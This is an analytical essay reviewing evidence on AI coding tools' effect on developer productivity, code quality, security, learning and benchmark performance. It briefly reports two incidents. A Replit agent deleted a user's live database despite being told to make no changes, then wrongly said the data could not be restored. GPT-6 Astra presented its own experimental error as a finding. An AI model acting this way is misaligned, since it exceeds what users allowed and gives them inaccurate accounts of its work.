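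The evidence on releases is weaker. For supervised agents, the confidence interval for the increase in releases runs from about 15% to 25%, but the results differ by tool. Users of Claude Code made 29% more releases, with an interval of 17% to 41%, while the estimates for Copilot's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Claude Code may be better, or it may attract more skilled developers. The analysis also excludes anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, so it misses people who published their first program with the help of AI.

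Newly released software may also find no users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores and slightly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase on any of the four sites, and a growing share of apps failed to attract even a modest number of users.

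Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't discovered them yet. The comparison also leaves out software that firms write for their own use, and it counts apps made for personal use as failures to find an audience. It is good evidence that value increased much less than the amount of code did, but not that the tools reduced the amount of useful software.

### From faster coding to total output

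The gap between code and finished software follows largely from how little of the job is coding. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR set out a formula for the relationship, in order to estimate what an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implied for its researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion, but the formula is a standard one in economics:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

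U is the factor by which total output rises. β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI, g is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and σ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how easily extra code can replace other work. The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding and that developers divide their time in the most productive way.

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time and AI makes it three times as fast. If σ is 0, every feature needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Work that took an hour now takes 0.8 hours, because the coding shrinks from 0.3 hours to 0.1 and the rest still takes 0.7. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. This special case is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when one part of it speeds up. Bennett's calculation from Brooks, in which removing all the coding time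 made a developer only 1.2 times as fast, is the same law with a coding share of one-sixth.

If σ is above 0, developers can substitute some code that is easy to produce for other work. For example, they might build three versions of a feature and compare them instead of holding long meetings about the design. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches g^β = 3^0.3, or about 1.39. At σ = 2 it gives 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 = 1.6.

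| σ | Coding 1.5 times as fast | Coding 3 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| Approaching 1 | 1.13 | 1.39 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.60 | No limit |

For modest speedups, the share of time spent coding matters a great deal, but σ becomes important only when coding gets much faster.

Demirer and colleagues apply a similar model to each stage of production, from lines of code to releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between one stage's output and human effort at the next is 0.25. Unlike Kwa, they hold human effort at the later stages fixed. Even unlimited code then multiplies the next stage's output by at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1)), where θ is the percentage by which that output initially rises for each 1% more code. If θ is 0.5, output can rise by at most 26%.

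Their estimate may overstate the bottleneck, because models tend to write longer code for the same job, which inflates the early measures. In METR's first trial, Kwa notes, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. But longer code can't explain the whole gap. A 741% increase means 8.4 times as much code. Dividing that by 2.57 still leaves 3.3 times as much, compared with 1.2 times as many releases.

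The formula also helps interpret Chen and Stratton's results, which measure how much more code firms produced, not how much faster developers wrote it. When σ is close to 1, total output rises by M^β, where M is the factor by which the amount of code rises. With a coding share of 30%, the August increases of 23% in pull requests and 30% in lines of code imply a rise in finished output of about 6% to 8%. The November increases imply 10% to 12%, close to the measured 13.7%. The small rise in resolved issues is therefore roughly what we should expect if coding takes about a third of the time. If it takes half, the August figures imply 11% to 14%, which is near or above the 12% limit, and explaining the shortfall would require slower reviews.

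### Could the small gain be a loss?

Critics can point out that firms bought the tools and produced far more code, but their software output rose only a little. Enthusiasts can reply that output did rise, and that the latest estimate of the increase is larger. Neither point settles whether firms are worse off.

The bottleneck alone can't make firms worse off, because U in Kwa's formula never falls below 1 when coding gets faster. The bottleneck also limits the loss when coding gets slower. If AI made coding take 19% longer, as in METR's first trial, and coding were 30% of the job, total output would fall by about 5% under Amdahl's law.

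Faster coding reduces total output only if it makes the non-coding work take longer. In the example with σ = 0, AI saves 0.2 hours from each hour of work, so the non-coding work would have to take 29% longer to cancel the gain. If developers originally spent a tenth of their time on review, review time would have to triple to cancel it alone. Chen and Stratton's estimate of a 43.4% increase in review labour is far below that. But if AI made coding only 1.1 times as fast, it would save less than 3% of the total time, and a 30% increase in review would cancel that saving.

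The August estimates are compatible with a fall in output. The usual confidence interval is symmetric around the estimate, so if resolved issues rose by 3% and the upper limit is 12%, the lower limit is a fall of 6%. If the November estimate, an increase of 13.7%, is right at the border of statistical significance, its interval runs from about zero to about 27%. Those figures make a substantial fall in finished output unlikely, but they don't rule out a very small gain.

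Firms must also pay for the tools. At a dollar a minute, a programmer who works 160 hours a month costs $9,600. A $200 monthly subscription adds 2% to that cost, and heavy agent use at $1,000 a month adds 10%. If extra output is worth what it would have cost to produce by hand, a firm with a 3% gain comes out slightly ahead with the subscription but loses far more than that with heavy agent use. A 13.7% gain exceeds either cost. A firm can therefore lose money on the tools even when its output rises, but only if the gain is small or the spending is heavy.

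If the number of engineers stays the same, the count of resolved issues already reflects the hours lost to review, because the reviewers work for the same firms. Subtracting those hours would count them twice. This is an advantage over the company trials, where someone who completed more pull requests might have been taking up colleagues' time. The count still misses drawbacks that don't reduce it, such as unpaid overtime, less time for training junior colleagues, and faults that surface later.

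Demirer and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the claim that the tools are worse than useless on average, at least for people who choose to use them. Their intervals for the effect on releases exclude zero for both autocomplete and supervised agents, and none of their estimates for individual tools is negative. But the data cover public projects, and developers who expected little from AI had no reason to adopt it, so the results are weaker evidence about employees whose managers require them to use it.

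### What a firm's adoption date hides

In an earlier post about the research, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption of assistants from when it began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. From then on, all its developers count as working at an adopting firm, including any who never open the tool. In the company trials, 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot.

The estimates therefore average over users and non-users. If half of a firm's developers use agents and the others' output doesn't change, a 23% increase in pull requests across the firm means a 46% increase among users. Likewise, a 5% fall across the firm would mean a 10% fall among users, and a firm-wide interval of −6% to +12% would mean an interval of −12% to +24% for users. Low take-up is a good reason to expect larger effects on users than on the firm as a whole, but it doesn't show whether those effects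 are gains or losses.

Some developers also use AI before their employer buys it, through personal accounts or free chatbots. This makes firms that have not yet adopted the tools look more like adopters, so the comparison understates the tools' effect, whether good or bad. Most firms that adopted agents had presumably used assistants first. If so, the estimates for agents measure what agents add to assistants, not the difference between AI and no AI.

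Jellyfish reports that the quarter of companies with the highest AI adoption had twice the pull-request throughput of low adopters. This comparison accounts for how much companies use the tools, but it brings back the selection problem, because companies that adopt AI eagerly may already have been faster. A firm-wide average also combines developers building new products with experts maintaining old ones. A small overall gain could hide a real loss among the experts, so these records can't test the expert-maintenance reading.

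## Defects, security and maintenance costs that appear later

Counts of finished features and releases leave out faults that nobody has found yet. A defender of the strong form can therefore accept every speed gain described so far and still argue that developers will later lose more time than they saved. On this view, they will have to repair hidden faults, close security holes and work in code that has become harder to change, and they may also have learned less. Programmers call the extra future work that shortcuts create "technical debt".

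As with hidden faults, technical debt counts against the tools only if human-written code would not have left it. For the tools to be worse than useless, this extra debt must take more time to deal with than the tools saved. Few studies of code quality measure hours, and many compare generated code with flawless code instead of the imperfect code that teams write.

### What warnings and complexity scores measure

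Researchers can't read thousands of projects themselves, so they use software to grade them. A static analyser such as SonarQube examines source code without running it and warns wherever the code matches a known pattern of likely bugs, security weaknesses or poor structure. Some warnings are false alarms, and a simple count treats trivial and serious warnings alike. Analysers also miss many problems. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74%.

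SonarQube's "cognitive complexity" score estimates how hard code is to follow. It adds a point for each condition or loop, plus an extra point for each level of nesting. Three conditions in a row score 3, but three nested conditions score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A codebase's total also rises when someone adds a clear, useful function that contains a condition, so a higher total can result from added code even if none of it is tangled.

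Averages have the opposite weakness, since they can hide how much the code has grown. In *Echoes of AI*, one participant used AI to add 10,788 lines to a small web application, about 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library. The code received the second-highest maintainability rating in that phase of the experiment, because the rating is an average over files and has no penalty for size. Neither kind of score measures how many hours of work the code will require.

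### Faster growth and more complicated code

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used the configuration files left by the Cursor editor to identify 806 open-source projects that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects in a difference-in-differences design. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same design to coding agents, dating adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent. It analysed 401 projects with no trace of an AI code editor separately from 117 that had already used one.

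The table shows the average change after adoption.

| Outcome | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%, not significant | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months, while warnings and complexity stayed high. He and colleagues found that projects add fewer lines after their complexity rises, which is consistent with technical debt, but the effect is too small to explain the whole decline. Their coefficient of −0.718 means that doubling a project's complexity multiplies the next month's lines by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, a fall of 39%. (The paper gives 64.5%, which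 is the increase needed to reverse that fall.) A 42% increase in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%. In the same model, adopting Cursor multiplies lines added by 2.8, so most of the gain should have remained.

He et al. suspect that many developers tried Cursor, grew frustrated and stopped using it. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, which supports this explanation.

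A project that stops using Cursor but keeps the complicated code could eventually lose more lines than it gained. It gained two to four months' worth of extra lines in the first month. If it then loses 22% of a normal month's lines every month, the losses will exceed the gain after 9 to 18 months. This estimate is crude because it assumes that every line is equally useful and that nobody cleans up the code. He et al. tracked the effects for six months after adoption, during which the pace returned to normal but did not clearly fall below it.

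Much of the technical debt also comes from the codebase growing. When He and colleagues controlled for codebase size, Cursor raised complexity by only 9% and had no significant effect on warnings. A project that grew as fast without Cursor would therefore have had about as many warnings. The comparison projects reflect ordinary practice rather than an ideal, although their developers may have used other AI tools.

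Projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent showed no sign of losing their early gains within six months. They were still adding between 49% and 109% more lines per month than expected. Projects that already used an AI editor did worse, with an estimated 61% fewer lines and 35% fewer commits than expected by the sixth month. But their complexity was already unusually high two months before they adopted agents, which the agents can't have caused, and Agarwal and colleagues had only 73 comparison projects for this group. These estimates also measure the effect of adding agents to an AI editor rather than the effect of using AI instead of working by hand.

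### Do experienced developers end up doing the repairs?

A project can produce more while its most experienced maintainers lose time. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft, from July 2020 to July 2022. In June 2021, GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot that officially supported five programming languages. Xu and colleagues could not see who used it, so they compared projects written mainly in those languages with projects in seven others.

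After the preview, projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines and received 4.3% more pull requests. Contributors also made 2.4% more follow-up changes for a given number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues call these extra changes technical debt, but contributors make them during review, so most of the extra work happens before the project accepts the code.

Their main result is that core contributors, the quarter who had made the most commits before the preview, made 19% fewer commits afterwards and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped newcomers and left experts to check the results.

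The extra reviewing seems too small to explain the drop in commits. Someone who spent eight hours a week on reviews would now spend about half an hour more, unless each review also took much longer. The same regressions imply that core contributors submitted about 7% more pull requests, so they may have put similar work into fewer commits. People selected for an unusually busy year also tend to be less busy the next year, with or without Copilot, and those selected for a quiet year tend to be busier. The published equation has no separate trend for core contributors, so the estimated effect of Copilot may include some of this natural change. The paper also overstates the fall relative to other contributors, giving 42.9% where its coefficient implies 30%.

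*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), which uses GitHub's data on the share of Copilot users in each project, found by contrast that core developers benefited more. Their contributions grew more than those of peripheral developers, even though peripheral developers adopted Copilot at a higher rate. Reviews took longer for both groups, as they did inside firms.

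Copilot may therefore have given reviewers more to do, but the evidence that it made experts less productive is weak and covers only the first version of Copilot. Even by Xu and colleagues' figures, the projects as a whole produced more.

### Handing the code to another developer

A more direct way to measure maintenance costs is to time other developers as they extend the code. *Echoes of AI* did this and found no significant difference between code written with and without AI, but its figures show how large a difference it could have missed. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application. Those who liked working with AI used it, mostly Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and the others did not. In the second phase, 75 new participants each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random.

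The median time was 136 minutes for those who inherited AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower (p = .56).

This is the right comparison for testing the strong form of the claim, because the alternative was code that real developers had written for the same task. The experiment rules out a very large maintenance penalty, but it had too few participants to detect a moderate one. The researchers had calculated that the second phase needed 128 people.

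In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% lower with AI. For a feature that takes three hours without AI, that would save 55 minutes. At the unfavourable end of the interval, one later extension would take 38 minutes longer, leaving a small net saving, but a second would turn that into a net loss. At the central estimate, the next developer would save time too. The first-phase figure is less reliable than the second-phase one because whether developers used AI depended on their preference, not random assignment.

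The experiment covered one round of changes to a small program, using tools from late 2024. It can't show what happens after years of changes, or when agents write most of the code. The lead researcher works for CodeScene, which sells tools for measuring code quality and supplied the experiment's maintainability ratings. The completion times do not depend on those ratings.

### Insecure code, compared with what?

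Security flaws fit the argument about later costs, since a program can work perfectly until somebody attacks it. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early research, which tested models that are now several generations old and gave mixed results. Pearce and colleagues found weaknesses in about 40% of 1,689 programs that Copilot generated. In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 students and professionals, those who had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code. But Sandoval and colleagues found little difference among 58 students, and in a study of 25 people by Asare and colleagues, Copilot users produced more secure solutions to the harder problem.

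Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families on 119 short programming tasks. In every family, the newest model wrote more code that worked and passed the security tests than the oldest did. But every family still produced some working code that failed the security tests, and some of the newest models made mistakes that their predecessors had avoided.

The results look much worse on larger tasks that researchers chose for their difficulty. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities, from a function to thousands of lines. Six agents had to write the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded. The agents produced working code in 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but the best of them, Claude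 Fable 5, produced code that was also secure in only 25.1%. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) had similarly found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of agents' working code.

One failure shows why users would not notice a security defect. The model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded archives. It wrote its own test program with 33 checks, fixed a bug that the checks exposed, and produced code that passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the code read data files using a library's default setting, which lets an uploaded file specify which kinds of object the program creates, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the library's safe setting.

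A score of 25% is low, but the original code would have scored zero, because Wu and colleagues chose tasks where the project's developers had left a vulnerability and accepted a security test only if the original code failed it. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents avoid mistakes that other programmers are known to have made, not how often they make mistakes in general. Agents that remember the original code may also reproduce its flaw, as Wu and colleagues observed in several of the models. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was among those tested and ranked in the middle.

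Asking a model for secure code can help substantially. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2% and two other models improved by 16 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved. The request did little to prevent flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data the program should keep private. *SecureForge* (2026) found that more than 13% of code from leading models was vulnerable even after explicit instructions to write securely.

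Unlike these benchmarks, the study by Jost and colleagues includes code written by people without AI. They hired freelance developers to build the login and link-management features of a small website, told all of them to pay attention to security, and assigned them to use either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The analysis covers 159 people, 138 of whom submitted working code. The table shows the share of working submissions with each flaw.

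| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection (input can run as a database command) | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (input can run as code in a visitor's browser) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another site can act in a user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

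On average, developers without AI avoided 1.81 of the five flaws, while those using free Gemini avoided 2.07 and those using paid Gemini avoided 2.26. Neither these differences nor those in completion time are statistically significant. The researchers could not verify that everyone followed the rules about AI, and freelancers earning $60 for a task may be less careful than a company's security team. Still, the result shows why a high rate of flaws in generated code is not proof that people would have done better.

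The case that costs compound is stronger where agents work on old code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. The effect was only 3.4% when agents built separate web applications next to insecure ones. Agents can thus repeat one old flaw several times in new code, and developers who rarely read the code may not notice.

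When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Teams can therefore catch many of these flaws with a cheap second pass by the agent. The figure doesn't show how much time false alarms would waste, because Sun and colleagues asked only about code they already knew to be vulnerable. Developers also copy bad examples from one another, and the experiment did not measure how often they would have copied these.

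### Learning less

One participant in the Gemini experiment trusted the generated code but admitted not knowing enough about security to judge it. If AI keeps programmers from learning about security, it could make later code checks slower and less reliable, even if it saves time now.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in research for Anthropic, published in January 2026 as *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. All completed short tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

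The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which people need most when generated code goes wrong. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. For someone who will maintain Trio code for years, this is evidence of a net loss, because the tool reduced learning without clearly saving time. Anthropic sells coding tools, so the result runs against its commercial interest.

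The loss matters much less to someone who needs the library once. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts or how many hours of extra work it would cause later. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it for explanations or checked their understanding typically scored 65% or more, while those who left the coding or debugging to it scored below 40%. Shen and Tamkin did not assign these habits at random, so more motivated learners may have asked more questions. The trial gives beginners a good reason to keep asking questions, but it provides little evidence about experts using tools they already understand.

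### One large loss among many small gains

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

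If the backup had failed, rebuilding the data might have taken, say, 1,000 hours. In Lefkowitz's example with a success rate of one half, the tool saves 23 minutes per task, so it would take about 2,600 tasks to save that much time. If such a disaster happened more than once in 2,600 tasks, the tool would do net harm even though nearly every user saw it save time.

An ordinary productivity trial would almost certainly miss a risk this small. In METR's first trial, developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed. If the risk of disaster were exactly 1 in 2,600 per task, there would be a 95% chance that none of those tasks caused one. Researchers would have to observe about 7,800 tasks without a disaster to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. The hidden-fault calculation is the same for rare disasters as for common bugs, but the data it needs are much harder to collect.

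As with ordinary faults, only the risk that the tools add counts against them. In 2017 an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab accidentally deleted data from its live database while trying to fix a problem, and the company permanently lost about six hours of users' changes. Neither case shows how often agents or people cause such failures per task, so the two cases can't establish which is riskier.

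Teams can also limit the damage without giving up the tools. After the SaaStr incident, Replit announced that it would separate the databases agents use for development from the live ones. That precaution costs little once it is in place, but others take up expensive staff time. Jost and colleagues mention an outage after which Amazon brought in senior engineers to deal with problems from AI-assisted changes. The average should include the hours such engineers spend on this work, even on the many days when nothing goes wrong.

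## What models get right on their own, by kind of task

Whether the tools save time depends heavily on how often a model does a task correctly without help. Researchers measure this by having models work alone and grading the results. Success rates vary greatly with the kind of task and with who or what grades the work.

### How benchmarks grade code

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading. One of the best known for coding, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the codebase from before the fix. It edits the code, and a program then runs tests that the project's real fix passes. If the agent's code passes them too, the issue counts as resolved. Around the time of METR's first trial, the best models resolved 40% to 52% of the issues.

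Code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use, because tests try only a limited number of inputs. For example, a function meant to find the largest number in a list might start from zero and replace it with any larger number it finds. It would pass every test with positive numbers but return zero for a list of only negative numbers. Most tests also don't check how the code is written, so they miss code that duplicates an existing function or breaks the project's conventions.

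Tests can also be too strict, which can make a benchmark score too low. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. The issue may also leave out requirements that contributors settled in a long discussion.

Models may also have seen the solutions to public benchmarks during training. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) avoids this problem by using ten tasks from companies' private codebases, in areas such as billing and tax calculation. Eight combinations of model and agent software each had eight scored attempts at every task, for a total of 640. The most successful combination, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, resolved the task in 38.8% of its attempts.

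Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the average doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time. An agent that always solves the same four of the ten is more useful than one that solves each of them 40% of the time, because users can learn which tasks to give it.

### Would maintainers merge the code?

METR (2026) tested how often code that passes the tests would satisfy the people responsible for a project. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) reviewed 296 patches, which are proposed code changes, written by agents. The patches addressed 95 issues, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents used five models, the oldest an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

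The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from people. They accepted 68% of the human patches, so even good code often fails to satisfy a particular reviewer. Most of the rejected ones were close, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR's counts imply that the agents passed the tests on 56% of the issues on average, but that maintainers would have merged their solutions to only about 21%. Maintainers would therefore have merged roughly 37% of the patches that passed, a little over half the rate for human patches.

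The tests were rarely too strict in this sample. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the agents. They had one attempt and no feedback, while the human authors had usually revised their patches in response to comments. On the other hand, METR removed debugging files that the agents had left behind and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work.

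Some reasons for rejection were more serious than others. Some patches ignored the project's standards or were too wordy, which a developer may be able to fix in minutes. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, and these are more dangerous because they passed the tests and so look finished. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were only matters of code quality.

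In Lefkowitz's 45-minute example, attempts had to succeed about 24% of the time to break even, so a success rate of 21% would fall just short. But a failed attempt is worthless in that example, whereas many of the rejected patches were usable drafts. They were also probably quick to read, since the human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average.

METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown in its first trial slightly less surprising. The developers in that trial worked on projects with similarly strict standards, and one project, scikit-learn, appears in both studies. But the newest model in the merge study is more than a year old. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the difference was only weakly significant. When METR included only models that had been the best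 available, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend is too uncertain to give a reliable estimate of the acceptance rate for current models.

### How long a task can models finish?

Benchmarks with a fixed set of short tasks become less informative once models solve most of them. METR therefore measures a model's "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as how long people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR has models attempt tasks that people have also attempted, then fits a curve relating the models' success to the time people needed.

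*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure follows METR's usual convention, the models still fail about half the tasks of that length.

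Most users need better odds than that, at least for work they can't check easily. METR's standard curve can be written as

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, or 50%. The table assumes a 40-hour horizon and a β of 1, so doubling a task's length halves the odds. These figures are illustrative, not METR's estimates. The last column is the success rate times the task's length. By Lefkowitz's formula, this is the most time an attempt can take up before the tool stops saving time.

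| Success rate | Length of task for a person | Break-even time for prompting, waiting and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 4.4 hours | 4 hours |
| 95% | 2.1 hours | 2 hours |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |

An agent that fails half of its week-long tasks can therefore still save a lot of time, if the user can prompt it and check the result in less than 20 hours per attempt. Checking is easy if the goal is to make a program run faster and someone can time it. It could be impossible if the result is thousands of lines of unfamiliar code and the tests miss important faults. A time horizon does not measure how hard the results are to check.

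The horizons are also uncertain, mainly because long tasks are scarce and expensive to test. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved nearly every task in the set, so the few it failed strongly affected the estimate. For many of the longest tasks, METR had to guess how long a person would take. Analysis choices also started to matter more. That month, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

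The November update added much longer tasks, which helps with the shortage but doesn't make human times easier to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary differences between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of one 40-hour week could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

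The same proportional increase in task length does not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

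A harsher criticism is that the horizons don't carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Extrapolating METR's chart to early September gives 26.7 hours as the longest task that the best models could finish with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

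Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, but when Naam matches the models, the extrapolations are still 33 and 41 times the companies' figures. The extrapolations are also based on a general index of AI capabilities, not on direct measurements by METR, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that real work is harder for models than test tasks of the same length, because real tasks are messier and less well defined.

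If 12 minutes is right for a particular kind of work, there is little time to save. At 80% reliability, prompting, waiting and checking would have to take less than 9.6 minutes per attempt to save any, and in Lefkowitz's example they take 11.

### Work that tests can't grade

The METR update also included tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its employees found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that judgements such as choosing a research direction can't be graded automatically during training the way code can.

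The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work and graded them by the standard it uses for employees. In the first round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65% each. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in that round fully met the standard on any task.

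The 82% average in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) is the share of requirements that the work met, not the share of tasks at which the model succeeded. Hong, Burnham and Bye say that only a score of 100% would make it fine to automate a task. By Lefkowitz's definition of success, in which the user needs no further prompt, the success rate was zero. But work that meets most of the requirements can save time if a person can quickly find and fix what is wrong.

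The finding that models failed every task also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In the remaining tasks, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required picking up a style or deciding what mattered. In the November round, two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre.

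On tasks that combined code with judgement, the models could write a working program and still get the wrong result. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their output so much that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own setup. Ordinary tests would not have caught the mistake because the code did what it was written to do, so catching it required understanding the purpose of the experiment.

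Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results but were 17 percentage points apart on Epoch's own work, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on benchmarks. Models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model is not a good substitute for a human reviewer when checking open-ended work.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Records from GitHub look much more favourable. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues found that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this result with the limited benefits found in experiments with experienced developers. The merge rate is also more than twice the rate at which METR's maintainers accepted patches that passed tests.

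The two results measure different things. METR's agents worked alone on issues from a benchmark. A developer who uses Claude Code decides what to ask for, can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it, and can fix the problems that reviewers find. Watanabe and colleagues found that only about 55% of the merged pull requests went in without further changes, which is about 46% of all 567 submitted. That figure still leaves out failed attempts that developers discarded before submitting them.

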